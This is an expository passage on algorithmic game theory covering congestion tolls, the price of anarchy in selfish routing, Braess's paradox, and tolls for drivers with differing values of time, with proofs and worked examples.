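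The optimal flow may not be the only equilibrium under these tolls. Suppose a road splits in two, and the faster branch saves one unit of time but can carry only one unit of traffic per unit of time. When more traffic than that arrives, the best flow fills the fast branch and sends the rest along the slow one. The toll on the fast branch must then be worth exactly one unit of time, which leaves drivers indifferent between the branches, so everybody taking the slow branch is also an equilibrium. The fast branch takes the same time whether it is empty or just at capacity, so emptying it doesn't draw drivers back, as it would on Pigou's narrow road, which is quicker when empty. Frascaria and Olver show that separate tolls for separate lanes rule out the bad equilibria.

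Tolls that stay constant over time cause other problems. Without tolls, if traffic enters at a constant rate, the equilibrium settles into a permanent pattern within finite time. With the constant tolls studied in *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (2025), it may not settle in finite time, and different equilibria can have different costs.

### When tolls can produce the best flow

Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026), in *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, asked which flows over time can be turned into an equilibrium by tolls. In their model, users set off at fixed times and may differ in origin, destination and costs. Tolls can vary over time but cannot be negative, and everybody who enters a road at the same moment pays the same.

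Their test fixes every travel time at its value in a target flow. It then looks for the routing of all users that has the least total travel time without putting more traffic on any road at any moment than the target does. If tolls make the target an equilibrium, no user can lower their own sum of time and toll, so no other routing has a lower total of time and tolls. Users pay no more in tolls under a routing within the target's traffic limits than under the target, so that routing cannot take less total time. The target therefore passes the test. Conversely, if the target passes and the limits have well-defined prices, those prices give the tolls.

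The test is much simpler when there is a single destination. If users care about time and every road takes time to travel, tolls can produce a flow exactly when no one drives through the destination. No toll can make drivers keep going once they have arrived. The condition doesn't depend on how good the flow is, so tolls can produce very bad flows as well as good ones.

In *Are System Optimal Dynamic Flows Implementable by Tolls?*, Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2025) proved that with one destination, the flow with the lowest total travel time never sends drivers past their destination, under two assumptions. Extra traffic must never make a road faster, and if more cars have entered a road by every moment, more must have left it by every moment. Vickrey's queues satisfy both. They show that if drivers who pass the destination stop there instead, everybody else can be rerouted without adding to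 the total travel time. Tolls can therefore make the best flow an equilibrium when there is one origin and one destination, even if drivers value time differently. The 2026 characterisation extends this to several origins.

The assumptions matter. In one example in the 2025 paper, a road gets faster as more traffic uses it. The best flow sends a small early group over this road twice, which speeds it up for a larger group that follows. The total travel time is 17.5, compared with 18 for the only flow that tolls can produce.

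With several destinations, tolls can fail even with ordinary queues and identical values of time. The 2025 counterexample has five groups of drivers:

- Blue drivers arrive first at their destination, a junction where green drivers start soon afterwards.
- Green drivers then reach a narrow road just before yellow drivers, who also need it. The green drivers cause a queue there, which holds up the yellow drivers.
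- The delayed yellow drivers get to the next road just as a long stream of red drivers begins to fill it to capacity. The queue they cause cannot clear while red drivers keep coming, so every later red driver has to wait.
- Green drivers could take a detour instead, but they would then cause the same kind of queue for a long stream of pink drivers.

The blue drivers can prevent all this by driving past their destination and round a loop. They then form a queue in front of the green drivers, who reach the narrow road after the yellow ones. No toll can make the blue drivers do this. As the red and pink streams get longer, the waiting in any tolled equilibrium grows in proportion, but with the blue drivers' detour the red and pink drivers never queue. Graf and colleagues showed that if the clear roads are short enough, even the best tolled equilibrium can be worse than the optimum by any factor.

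The counterexample depends on fixed departure times. If the green drivers could leave two units of time later, they would reach the narrow road after the yellow drivers without help from the blue ones.

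## From 1999: how bad equilibrium can be with many small users

On a static network, marginal-cost tolls can make the optimum an equilibrium, so they can reduce total cost by at most the gap between the equilibrium without tolls and the optimum. Economists had known since Pigou that this gap exists, and transport researchers had learned to compute it for a particular network, but nobody had a bound that held for every network. Around 2000, computer scientists found that with affine latency and many small users, the equilibrium cost is at most 4/3 times the optimal cost on any network.

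### The worst equilibrium as a measure

*Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed the ratio behind the price of anarchy. Computer scientists already rated algorithms that have too little computing power, or that cannot see the future, by how far their results can fall short of the best one. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted the same kind of measure for a lack of coordination. Earlier researchers had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, because they were looking for ways to steer users towards that equilibrium.

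Their own model had a few players sending traffic over parallel links, and its social cost was the expected load on the busiest link instead of the sum of delays. Suppose two players each have one unit of traffic and toss separate coins to choose between two identical links. This is an equilibrium, because the other player is equally likely to be on either link. Half the time they choose the same link and the maximum load is 2, and otherwise it is 1. The expected maximum load is therefore 3/2, compared with an optimum of 1. In the journal version of the paper, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) prove that 3/2 is the worst ratio for two identical links, however many players there are. With m links the worst ratio grows like log m / log log m, so no constant bounds it for every m.

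According to Robinson's *The Price of Anarchy* (2004), the step to road networks began at a lunch in the fall of 1999, when Leonard Schulman told a group of theorists at Berkeley about a paradox that Dietrich Braess had discovered. Suppose one unit of traffic travels from s to t and has two routes. The upper route has a road with delay x, where x is the amount of traffic on it, followed by a road with delay 1. The lower route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Half the drivers take each route, and every trip takes 3/2.

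Adding a shortcut with no delay from the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one lets a driver use both roads with delay x and skip both roads with delay 1. This is never slower than either old route, so everybody does it, and every trip takes 2. In the best arrangement, nobody uses the shortcut and every trip still takes 3/2, so the ratio is 4/3, as on Pigou's roads. Papadimitriou, who was in the audience, asked whether one could bound the loss for all such networks.

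A toll of 1/2 on the shortcut restores the old equilibrium. With half the traffic on each old route, the shortcut route takes 1/2 + 1/2 in time and costs 1/2 in money, for a total of 3/2, the same as the old routes. Nobody uses the shortcut, so nobody pays the toll, and every driver saves half a unit of time without any refund.

Éva Tardos, who was visiting Berkeley that semester, and her student Tim Roughgarden answered Papadimitriou's question within months. They first presented *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) in 2000. The paper covers any network with any number of origins and destinations, uses the nonatomic model, and measures cost as the sum of all delays.

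### The 4/3 theorem

Beckmann's function already gives a bound of 2. For a road with latency ax + b, its term in Φ is ax²/2 + bx, which lies between half the road's social cost, ax² + bx, and the whole of it. If x is an equilibrium and x* an optimum, then

SC(x) ≤ 2Φ(x) ≤ 2Φ(x*) ≤ 2SC(x*),

where the middle step holds because the equilibrium minimises Φ. Roughgarden and Tardos knew of no earlier bound of even this kind.

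The proof that lowers the bound from 2 to 4/3 builds up the optimum in two stages. Halving every flow in the equilibrium gives an optimal way to route half the traffic, because the marginal cost of a road at half its load, 2a(x/2) + b, equals its equilibrium delay, ax + b. This half-size flow costs at least a quarter of the equilibrium cost. Routing the other half of the traffic adds at least the equilibrium delay per driver, which comes to another half of the equilibrium cost. So any way to route all the traffic costs at least 3/4 of what the equilibrium costs.

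José Correa, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses later found a proof that is shorter and easier to generalise. The argument for Beckmann's function already showed that, with every road's delay fixed at its equilibrium value, no other routing y of the same traffic has a lower total:

Σₑ ℓₑ(xₑ) xₑ ≤ Σₑ ℓₑ(xₑ) yₑ.

This condition is a variational inequality. Its left side is the social cost of the equilibrium. Its right side combines the loads of y with the delays of x, and the rest of the proof compares this sum with the true cost of y.

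For one road, split the hybrid term as

ℓ(x)y = ℓ(y)y + (ℓ(x) − ℓ(y))y.

The first part is the road's contribution to the social cost of y. The second part is zero or negative if y ≥ x, because latency never falls as load rises. If y < x, it is the area of a rectangle with width y and height ℓ(x) − ℓ(y).

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, bound this area with a picture. The latency line rises from height b at load 0 to height ℓ(x) at load x. Together with the vertical axis and a horizontal line at height ℓ(x), it encloses a right triangle of width x and height ax. The rectangle fits inside this triangle, with one corner at the right angle and the opposite corner on the latency line.

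- The rectangle fills at most half of the triangle. Its area is ay(x − y), which is largest at y = x/2, where it equals ax²/4, and the triangle's area is ax²/2.
- The triangle fills at most half of the large rectangle with width x and height ℓ(x), because its own height ax is at most ℓ(x).

Therefore

(ℓ(x) − ℓ(y))y ≤ ¼ xℓ(x).

Summing over all roads gives SC(x) ≤ SC(y) + ¼SC(x), so ¾SC(x) ≤ SC(y) for every routing y. Taking y to be the optimum gives the 4/3 theorem. Another way to bound the mixed terms axy is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which the proofs for finitely many players use.

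Every step holds with equality for Pigou's roads. On the narrow road x = 1, y = 1/2 and b = 0, so the small rectangle is a quarter of the large one, and the wide road has the same delay in both outcomes. If the narrow road had a positive fixed delay b, the triangle would be a smaller part of the large rectangle, so the loss would be smaller.

### The parameter β

The proof uses the straight line only to get the factor 1/4. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, had already given that factor a name for other latency functions. For a function ℓ, let β(ℓ) be the largest value of

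y(ℓ(x) − ℓ(y)) / (xℓ(x))

over all loads x and y, with 0/0 counting as 0. For a class of latency functions, β is the supremum of β(ℓ) over the class. In the picture, β is the largest share of the rectangle xℓ(x) that a smaller rectangle can fill if it has to fit between the latency curve and the horizontal line at height ℓ(x).

By definition, ℓ(x)y ≤ ℓ(y)y + β·xℓ(x) on every road. Summing over roads and applying the variational inequality gives SC(x) ≤ SC(y) + β·SC(x), and therefore

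SC(x) ≤ SC(y) / (1 − β).

The argument requires latency functions to be continuous and nondecreasing. It does not require xℓ(x) to be convex, an assumption needed to guarantee that every equilibrium under marginal-cost tolls is optimal. Roughgarden's first general proof also assumed convexity. As Roughgarden recounts in the 2007 survey, Amir Ronen pointed out that the variational inequality would simplify the proof, and Correa and colleagues then found that using the inequality made the convexity assumption unnecessary.

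For polynomials with nonnegative coefficients and degree at most d, β is easy to compute. If the load on a road falls to a fraction t of its old value, the delay falls to no less than tᵈ times its old value, since every term of the polynomial shrinks by at most that factor. So β is at most the largest value of t(1 − tᵈ) for t between 0 and 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = (d + 1)^(−1/d), and then

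β = d / (d + 1)^(1 + 1/d).

For d = 1 this is again 1/4. The bound of 4/3 also holds for every concave latency function, meaning one whose slope never increases, because the delay at a fraction t of the load is at least t times the delay at the original load.

### Why two roads are enough

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, showed that the worst-case ratio in these formulas is no higher for large networks than for a pair of roads. This holds even when drivers with different origins and destinations get in each other's way and a central planner could keep them apart.

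Take any latency function ℓ and any load v. Let v units of traffic choose between a road with latency ℓ and a road whose delay is always ℓ(v). Everybody takes the first road, at a total cost of vℓ(v). If only y units take it, the cost is

yℓ(y) + (v − y)ℓ(v) = vℓ(v) − y(ℓ(v) − ℓ(y)).

The optimal cost is the equilibrium cost vℓ(v) minus the largest possible saving, which is β·vℓ(v) for the worst choice of v. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is then exactly 1/(1 − β). No network has a larger ratio, so two parallel roads give the worst case if the class of latency functions includes the constants.

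For polynomials, the worst case is Pigou's example with latency xᵈ on the narrow road.

| Degree d | β | Share of drivers on the narrow road at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 50% | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 58% | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 63% | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.535 | 67% | 2.151 |
| 10 | 0.715 | 79% | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.945 | 95% | 18.3 |

Degree 4 matters most to transport engineers because the US Bureau of Public Roads recommended a formula of that degree in 1964, and it is still the usual one. For large d, 1 − β is close to (1 + ln d)/d, so the price of anarchy grows without limit, in proportion to d/ln d.

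With degree 1,000, the narrow road takes almost no time until nearly everybody uses it, when its delay rises sharply to 1. In equilibrium, everybody uses it. Moving only 0.7% of the drivers to the wide road is optimal and cuts the total delay from 1 to about 0.008. A fixed toll of d/(d + 1), or 0.999, on the narrow road makes the optimum an equilibrium. As on Pigou's original roads, the drivers gain only if they get the revenue back.

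A class without constant functions needs a slightly larger network. If every road has latency 1 + x, a path of k roads with hardly any traffic has a delay of about k, and enough of these paths side by side act like a single road with constant delay k. Roughgarden used this to show that networks of separate paths from one origin to one destination give the worst case as long as some latency in the class is above zero on an empty road. Otherwise, the bound 1/(1 − β) still holds but may be too high. When every latency is a multiple of x, as in the earlier example with delays x and 2x, β is 1/4 but the equilibrium is always optimal.

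Data links are another case in which the formula matters. A link with capacity u that serves packets in a queue has an average delay of 1/(u − x) under standard assumptions, and this delay has no limit as the load approaches u. If the total traffic in the network is at most R and every link has a capacity of at least u > R, the price of anarchy is

½(1 + √(u/(u − R))).

It is 1.5 if the traffic amounts to three quarters of the smallest capacity, and 5.5 if it amounts to 99%.

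### Too little traffic, and too much

A network reaches the worst case only at certain levels of demand. With r units of traffic on Pigou's original two roads, the equilibrium costs r² if r is at most 1, and r if it is more. The optimum never puts more than half a unit on the narrow road, so it costs r² up to r = 1/2 and r − 1/4 above that. The ratio of equilibrium to optimal cost is 1 up to r = 1/2. It climbs to 4/3 at r = 1, where equilibrium traffic begins to use the wide road, and then declines to 8/7 at r = 2 and 40/39 at r = 10.

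Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, extended this picture to networks with many origins and destinations, where demand is a list of numbers instead of a single one. With affine latency, the possible demands divide into regions, and within each one drivers use the same set of routes. Wang and colleagues proved that the ratio in each region reaches its maximum on the boundary, where some route is about to come into use or drop out. Other researchers had shown that, under general assumptions, the ratio tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. Measurements on real networks, described in a later section, stay well below the theoretical limits.

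Correa and colleagues offer one explanation for the low measurements. Most trips take a good while even on an empty road. Suppose that on every road the delay with no traffic is at least a fraction η of the delay in equilibrium. Only the part of the delay that depends on traffic can then go into the small rectangle, so (1 − η)β can replace β, and the price of anarchy is at most

1 / (1 − (1 − η)β).

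If congestion at most doubles travel times, η is 1/2, and the limit drops from 2.151 to 1.365 for polynomials of degree 4 and from 4/3 to 8/7 for affine latency. Without any assumption about the shape of the latency functions, the price of anarchy is at most 1/η, which is 2 here. This limit does not apply to the degree-1,000 road because that road takes no time when it is empty.

### Selfish drivers against an optimum with more traffic

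For arbitrary latency functions, no constant bounds the ratio of total latency at equilibrium to total latency at the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos instead proved that, for all such functions, the total latency at equilibrium is at most that of the optimum for twice as much traffic between every origin and destination. Their proof changes the latency functions so that each road's delay at any load is at least its equilibrium delay. Correa and colleagues derive this bound, and a sharper result, from the inequality they had already used.

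Let x be an equilibrium and y any routing of 1 + β times as much traffic. Dividing all the loads in y by 1 + β gives a routing of the original traffic, so the variational inequality applies to it:

(1 + β)·SC(x) ≤ Σₑ ℓₑ(xₑ)yₑ.

The inequality for a single road holds for any two loads, even if they come from routings of different traffic. The right side is therefore at most SC(y) + β·SC(x), and subtracting β·SC(x) from both sides gives SC(x) ≤ SC(y).

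For affine latency β is 1/4, so the optimum costs at least as much as the equilibrium when it carries a quarter more traffic. In general β is at most 1, because y(ℓ(x) − ℓ(y)) can be positive only if y < x, and then it is at most xℓ(x). So doubling the optimum's traffic is always enough. If the optimum carries only 1 + δ times the traffic, the same steps with β replaced by 1 give SC(x) ≤ SC(y)/δ. For example, the equilibrium costs at most ten times as much as an optimum that carries 10% more traffic.

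The constants 5/4 and 2 are the smallest possible. On Pigou's roads, the equilibrium for one unit has cost 1, and the optimum for r units has cost r − 1/4, which equals 1 at r = 5/4. If the narrow road has latency xᵈ with a very large d, the equilibrium cost is still 1, but the optimum for r units has cost close to r − 1, which reaches 1 only when r is close to 2.

The extra traffic is only a device for comparison. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) gives the guarantee in a more practical form. If every latency function ℓ(x) is replaced by ℓ(x/2)/2, the equilibrium on the improved network costs no more than the optimum on the old one for the same traffic. For a queue with delay 1/(u − x), the new delay is 1/(2u − x), which is the delay after doubling the capacity. With such queues, an operator who doubles every link's capacity therefore does at least as well as one who keeps the old links and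 routes all the traffic optimally.

Doubling the lanes of a road gives it a delay of about ℓ(x/2), but the guarantee requires ℓ(x/2)/2, so the trip on an empty road must also take half as long. With the extra lanes alone, the equilibrium cost is guaranteed only to be at most twice the old optimum.

### Full roads and tolerant drivers

The 4/3 theorem assumes that a road can always take one more driver at some finite delay. With hard limits on capacity, several equilibria with different costs can exist, and Correa and colleagues show how bad the worst of them can be with a version of Braess's network. The two roads with delay x now carry at most half a unit of traffic each, and a direct road takes a long time M. If half the drivers take the shortcut route, they fill both of the limited roads. Every other route except the direct road uses one of those two, so the remaining drivers must take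 the direct road. The total travel time is (M + 1)/2, while the optimum, which uses the two old routes, is still 3/2. With M = 100, the ratio is almost 34.

The optimum in this example is also an equilibrium. More generally, Correa and colleagues proved that the equilibrium that minimises Beckmann's function within the capacity limits costs at most 1/(1 − β) times the optimum, the same bound as without limits. Drivers would reach the same traffic pattern on a network without limits if each full road had a fixed charge just high enough to hold traffic to its capacity.

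Drivers also do not compare routes to the second. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, let every driver accept a route that takes up to 1 + ε times as long as the fastest one, as people do when they follow a navigation app. On Pigou's roads, a tolerance of about 1% lowers the total delay by about 1%. But if ten copies of Pigou's roads follow one another, a planner can ask each driver to take the wide road in one of the ten stages, with a different stage for each tenth of the drivers. Every narrow road then carries 9/10 of the traffic, and each trip takes 9.1. That is about 1% longer than the fastest route, which takes 9, but 9% less than the equilibrium trip, which takes 10.

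Cheng and Jiang proved that when latencies are polynomials of degree d and the tolerance ε is small, the total delay can rise or fall from its equilibrium value by a fraction of up to about √(dε). With affine latencies, a tolerance of 1% can therefore change the total delay by about 10%. Here the shape of the network does matter. If a network consists only of roads joined end to end or side by side, which rules out shortcuts like Braess's, and no route has more than h roads, the total delay can rise by a fraction of at most ε and fall by at most about hε.

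## From 2003: users who value time differently, and tolls that are not refunded

The theorem that marginal-cost tolls make the optimum an equilibrium assumes that all users trade time against money at the same rate, and that users lose nothing by paying tolls because the authority refunds the revenue. *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) drops the first assumption and shows that suitable tolls still exist, though they are harder to find. Dropping the second assumption weakens the theorem much more.

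### Hurried and thrifty drivers

Suppose one unit of traffic can take any of three roads between two towns. With load x, the fast road takes x hours and the middle road takes 1/2 + x hours, while the slow road always takes an hour. Without tolls, three quarters of the drivers take the fast road and the rest take the middle one, and every trip lasts 45 minutes. At the optimum, the loads on the fast, middle and slow roads are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the trips last 30, 45 and 60 minutes. The marginal-cost tolls, expressed in time, equal the total delay that one more driver causes the others at these loads, which is 30 minutes on the fast road and 15 minutes on the middle road.

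Now suppose 60% of the drivers are hurried and value an hour at $40, while the other 40% are thrifty and value an hour at $10. A toll equivalent to thirty minutes on the fast road is then $20 for a hurried driver and $5 for a thrifty one. If each type pays its own rate, the old theorem applies and the optimum is an equilibrium. Cole and colleagues call this unsatisfying because the toll collector would have to know how much each driver values time. If everyone pays the same toll on a given road, the outcome depends on whose rate the authority uses to set it.

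| Toll on fast road | Toll on middle road | Loads (fast, middle, slow) | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 45.0 min |
| $5 (thrifty rate) | $2.50 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 41.9 min |
| $20 (hurried rate) | $10 | 0.425, 0.175, 0.40 | 41.9 min |
| $12.50 | $2.50 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 41.3 min |

The losses are small here, but no single rate of exchange between time and money gives the optimum. Whatever the rate, the marginal-cost toll on the fast road is twice the middle road's toll, while the optimum requires it to be five times the middle road's toll. At the optimum, some hurried drivers use the middle road, so the fast road must cost $10 more than the middle road, which is what the 15 minutes it saves are worth to them. Some thrifty drivers use the slow road, so the middle road must cost $2.50, which is what the 15 minutes it saves over the slow road are worth to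 them.

The difficulty comes from counting everybody's minutes equally while charging in dollars. If the planner instead minimises the total money value of the delay, the harm a driver causes is priced at what the delayed drivers' time is worth to them, and that price is the same whoever pays it. According to Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian, the transport researcher Dial showed that such value-weighted marginal-cost tolls minimise the value-weighted delay on networks with any number of origins and destinations. This objective gives more weight to an hour of a rich commuter's time than to an hour of a poor commuter's. In *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) prefer unweighted travel time for a different reason, that it better reflects the environmental impact of congestion.

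### A proof by fixed point

In the model of Cole and colleagues, a user's cost is the delay plus α times the toll, where α is the amount of time a dollar is worth to that user. α is 1/40 of an hour for the hurried drivers and 1/10 for the thrifty ones, and in general it can differ for every user. Their theorem covers any network with one origin, one destination and continuous latency functions that never decrease. If α is above some positive minimum, the same for all users, then there is a single toll for each road that makes an optimal outcome an equilibrium.

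Some condition on α is necessary. If a fraction z of the drivers do not care about money at all, no toll can keep them off a road whose delay is x when a fraction x of the drivers use it. If the alternative road takes a constant time less than 2z, the optimum puts a fraction smaller than z on the first road, and no toll can produce that split.

The proof adjusts tolls by a simple rule. Let xₑ* be the optimal load on road e, and let xₑ(τ) be the load in equilibrium when the tolls are τ. The new toll on the road is

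τₑ + xₑ(τ)/xₑ* − 1,

except that it may not go below 0 or above some very large ceiling T. The toll rises on roads with too much traffic and falls on roads with too little. In the example with three roads and no tolls, the fast road carries 1.5 times its optimal load, the middle road exactly its optimal load and the slow road nothing, so the rule adds 1/2 to the toll on the fast road and leaves the other two at zero.

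Small changes in the tolls change the loads only slightly, so the rule is a continuous map from the set of tolls between 0 and T into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves at least one assignment of tolls unchanged, though repeating the rule is not guaranteed to reach it. Under those tolls, each road either has its optimal load, has too much traffic and a toll of T, or has too little traffic and no toll.

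The remaining step is to show that the load is optimal on every road. With two parallel roads this is easy, because users of an overfull road with an enormous toll would switch to the almost empty, toll-free road next to it. In a larger network, the overfull and underused roads may be far apart. Cole and colleagues therefore use each junction's toll distance, which is the least toll a user must pay to reach it from the origin. If T is large enough, delays hardly matter to anybody, and users pay T on an overfull road only if the toll distance rises by at least 11T/12 from one end to the other. But the same total traffic has to cross every line between origin and destination, so wherever an overfull road crosses such a line, an underused and therefore toll-free road crosses it too. Cole and colleagues use these toll-free roads to show that the toll distance can rise by at most 2T/3 along the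 overfull road. This contradiction means that no road is overfull, so every load is optimal.

This argument assumes that latency functions are strictly increasing, that the optimum uses every road and that there are finitely many types of user. Cole and colleagues remove these assumptions one at a time, using a prohibitive toll on unused roads for the second and approximation for the other two. With finitely many types, every equilibrium under these tolls is optimal, but they could not rule out other, worse equilibria for a continuous range of types.

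### Tolls as prices for limited space

Brouwer's theorem does not help to find the tolls, and Cole and colleagues left open whether they exist when users have different origins and destinations. Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004), in *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games*, and Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (2004), in *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, independently used linear programming to prove that such tolls exist. Both proofs use essentially the same idea, in which the planner first decides how much traffic each road should carry and then rations that space among the users.

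Let x* be the optimal loads, and treat each road's delay as a constant, ℓₑ(xₑ*). Put users with the same origin, destination and value of time into a group i, with Dᵢ users who value an hour at θᵢ. Let qᵢᵣ be the number of users in group i who take route r, and let ℓᵣ(x*) be the delay on that route. The planner chooses the qᵢᵣ to

minimise Σᵢ Σᵣ θᵢ ℓᵣ(x*) qᵢᵣ,

so that everybody travels and no road e carries more than xₑ*. This is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the limits are linear. It has a solution, because the optimal routing itself respects the limits.

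Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose variables are prices for the limits of the first. Here there is a price pₑ ≥ 0 for space on each road and a number zᵢ for each group, and the dual is to

maximise Σᵢ Dᵢ zᵢ − Σₑ pₑ xₑ*, with zᵢ ≤ θᵢ ℓᵣ(x*) + Σ_{e∈r} pₑ for every route r open to group i.

The right side of the constraint is the value of a route's travel time plus the prices along the route. So if the prices are charged as tolls, zᵢ is at most the cost of group i's cheapest route. At the optimal solutions of the two problems, a group uses a route only if the constraint for that route holds with equality. All users are therefore on a cheapest route, which is the definition of equilibrium.

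The program only limits each road's load to xₑ*, but the loads in its solution should equal x*. If a road with some delay carried less than xₑ* and no road carried more, the total delay would be below the optimum, which is impossible. A road without any delay could carry less without changing the total, but the planner can avoid this by starting from optimal loads that cannot be reduced in this way.

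In the three-road example, the program fills the fast road with hurried drivers and puts another 0.1 units of them on the middle road. If the fast road had room for one more driver, a hurried driver could move there from the middle road and save $10, and a thrifty driver could take the vacated place on the middle road and save $2.50. Space on the fast road is therefore priced at $12.50. A place on the middle road is worth $2.50, and a place on the slow road is worth nothing. These values are the tolls in the last row of the table. The tolls that Frascaria and Olver found for flows over time are also prices for extra capacity.

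The planner only wanted to minimise total time, but the tolls also give the fast road to the people who value speed most. The average driver's time on the road cost $21 without tolls and costs $16.63 with them. Only $1.75 of this $4.38 saving comes from shorter trips, and the rest comes from sorting the drivers.

Cole and colleagues had also used a linear program to compute tolls, but it required as input the number of users of each type on each road at the optimum, and only the fixed-point theorem guaranteed that it had a solution. The 2004 program computes these numbers and can be used to prove that the tolls exist. It still requires the size of each group and its value of time, which a planner may not know.

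The argument needs only that no routing has lower loads than x* on some roads and higher loads on none, not that x* minimises the total delay. Fleischer and colleagues conclude that tolls can produce any traffic pattern that minimises a function of the loads that never falls when a load rises. A planner could therefore minimise the maximum delay instead of the average. The theorem also holds if delay depends on the type of user, or if traffic on one link slows another, as when neighbouring wireless links interfere. However, Fleischer and colleagues' upper bound on the tolls, though independent of the number of users, is exponential in the size of the network, and they give an example of a general congestion game that requires exponentially large tolls. The 2019 paper *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* extends the existence result to still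 more general cost functions.

### Which of the optimal tolls

Usually many different tolls produce the same loads. In the example, the authority could add $1 to the toll on all three roads without changing anybody's choice. Because the set of optimal tolls is the solution set of a linear program, a planner can pick the tolls that collect the least money or treat groups most equally.

Maheshwari and colleagues did the latter for a model of the San Francisco Bay Area's freeways, with drivers in three income groups. They compared four designs with the existing $7 toll on each bridge. A uniform toll that could apply to any road minimised total travel time, but it collected the most money and was the only design that did not lower travel costs for every group relative to the existing tolls. It had to be high for everybody to keep high-income drivers off a congested road. Tolls that varied with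 income produced the same traffic at a lower cost to users. They suggest that an authority could use income as a stand-in for the value of time, as toll-relief programmes for low-income drivers in California, Virginia and New York already do.

Finding the best tolls is much harder when the authority can toll only some roads. The problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no efficient algorithm solves it in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore used an approximate method for their two designs with tolls on only some roads.

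### When nobody gets the money back

The optimal tolls in the three-road example raise every driver's cost by $2.50, from $30 to $32.50 for a hurried driver and from $7.50 to $10 for a thrifty one. The average driver pays $6.88 in tolls, so refunding the revenue equally would leave everyone $4.38 better off than without tolls.

In 2005, Cole and colleagues asked how far tolls can lower total user cost, meaning delays plus tolls, when the tolls are not refunded. They returned to users who all value time equally and share one origin and one destination.

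Tolls can still help, as in Braess's network, where a toll of 1/2 on the shortcut saves every driver time and nobody pays it. Marginal-cost tolls, which are 1/2 on each road with delay x and zero elsewhere, produce the same traffic but cost drivers more.

| Tolls | Time per driver | Toll paid per driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Marginal-cost: 1/2 on both roads with delay x | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
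| 1/2 on the shortcut only | 3/2 | 0 | 3/2 |

With marginal-cost tolls, every driver saves half a unit of time and pays exactly that much for it.

### Marginal-cost tolls and road closures

The failure of marginal-cost tolls in this example is typical. Cole and colleagues proved that on any network with one origin, one destination and affine latency functions, marginal-cost tolls never reduce total user cost.

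The proof uses the same halving step as the first proof of the 4/3 theorem. A road with a marginal-cost toll costs its users as much at half load as it does at full load without the toll. So if each driver's cost at the equilibrium without tolls is c, the tolled network with half the traffic has an equilibrium in which each driver's cost is also c. By a result Hall proved in 1978, adding the other half of the traffic cannot lower a driver's cost, so with all the traffic each driver's cost in the tolled network is at least c.

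The same argument works if every latency has the form axᵖ + b with the same power p. Cole and colleagues constructed an exception on Braess's network with step-like latency functions, where marginal-cost tolls do lower total user cost, but they considered it contrived.

Other tolls can do better, as the toll on the shortcut does. But with affine latency, no toll does better than closing some of the roads. Suppose a toll could beat every closure in some networks, and take the smallest such network. Every road in it carries traffic under the best tolls, since deleting an unused road would give a smaller network of the same kind. As long as no road empties, the equilibrium equations are linear, so a driver's cost changes in proportion to any small change in a toll. Among the best tolls, choose the set with the smallest sum. Reducing one of these tolls slightly must raise the drivers' cost, because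 otherwise the smaller tolls would be at least as good. Increasing it slightly must then lower their cost, which is impossible because the tolls were already the best.

This limits the possible gain from tolls to a factor of 4/3. The delay at equilibrium without tolls is at most 4/3 of the optimum, and tolls can at best bring it down to the optimum while drivers pay nothing. Braess's network reaches this limit.

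### Larger gains, and how hard they are to find

With other latency functions, the gain can be much larger. Suppose the two roads with delay x in Braess's network instead have no delay up to a load of 1/2 and a delay of 1 at a load of 1. All drivers still use the shortcut, and each bears a cost of 2. Without the shortcut, half of them take each old route and each bears a cost of 1, so the cost falls by a factor of 2 in this network of four junctions. Cole and colleagues use larger versions of the network with n junctions to reach a factor of n/2, rounded down.

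They also show that no toll on any network can do better. The proof compares the equilibrium without tolls to the equilibrium under some toll, in which every driver bears a cost of D. If a road has at most as much traffic without the toll as with it, its delay without the toll is at most its cost with it. Every line separating the origin from the destination has such a road crossing it, because the same number of drivers must cross the line in both equilibria. These roads form chains through the network. Each chain adds at most D to the travel time from the origin and gets at least two junctions further, so about n/2 chains reach the destination and the travel time without tolls is at most about n/2 times D.

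For general latency functions, tolls can also be better than closures. Put two units of traffic on Braess's network. Replace the delay x on two of the roads with a delay of 0 up to a load of 3/2, rising to 1 at a load of 2. Replace the constant delay of 1 on the other two with a delay of 1 up to a load of 1/2, and 2 at loads noticeably above that. If the shortcut is free, everybody uses it and has a delay of 2. If it is closed, one unit of traffic takes each old route and the delay is again 2. Closing other roads does not help either. With a toll of 1 on the shortcut, one unit of traffic takes the shortcut and half a unit takes each old route. Every trip then costs 1, either in time or in money. The toll does better than a closure because it reduces traffic on the shortcut to the right level without emptying it.

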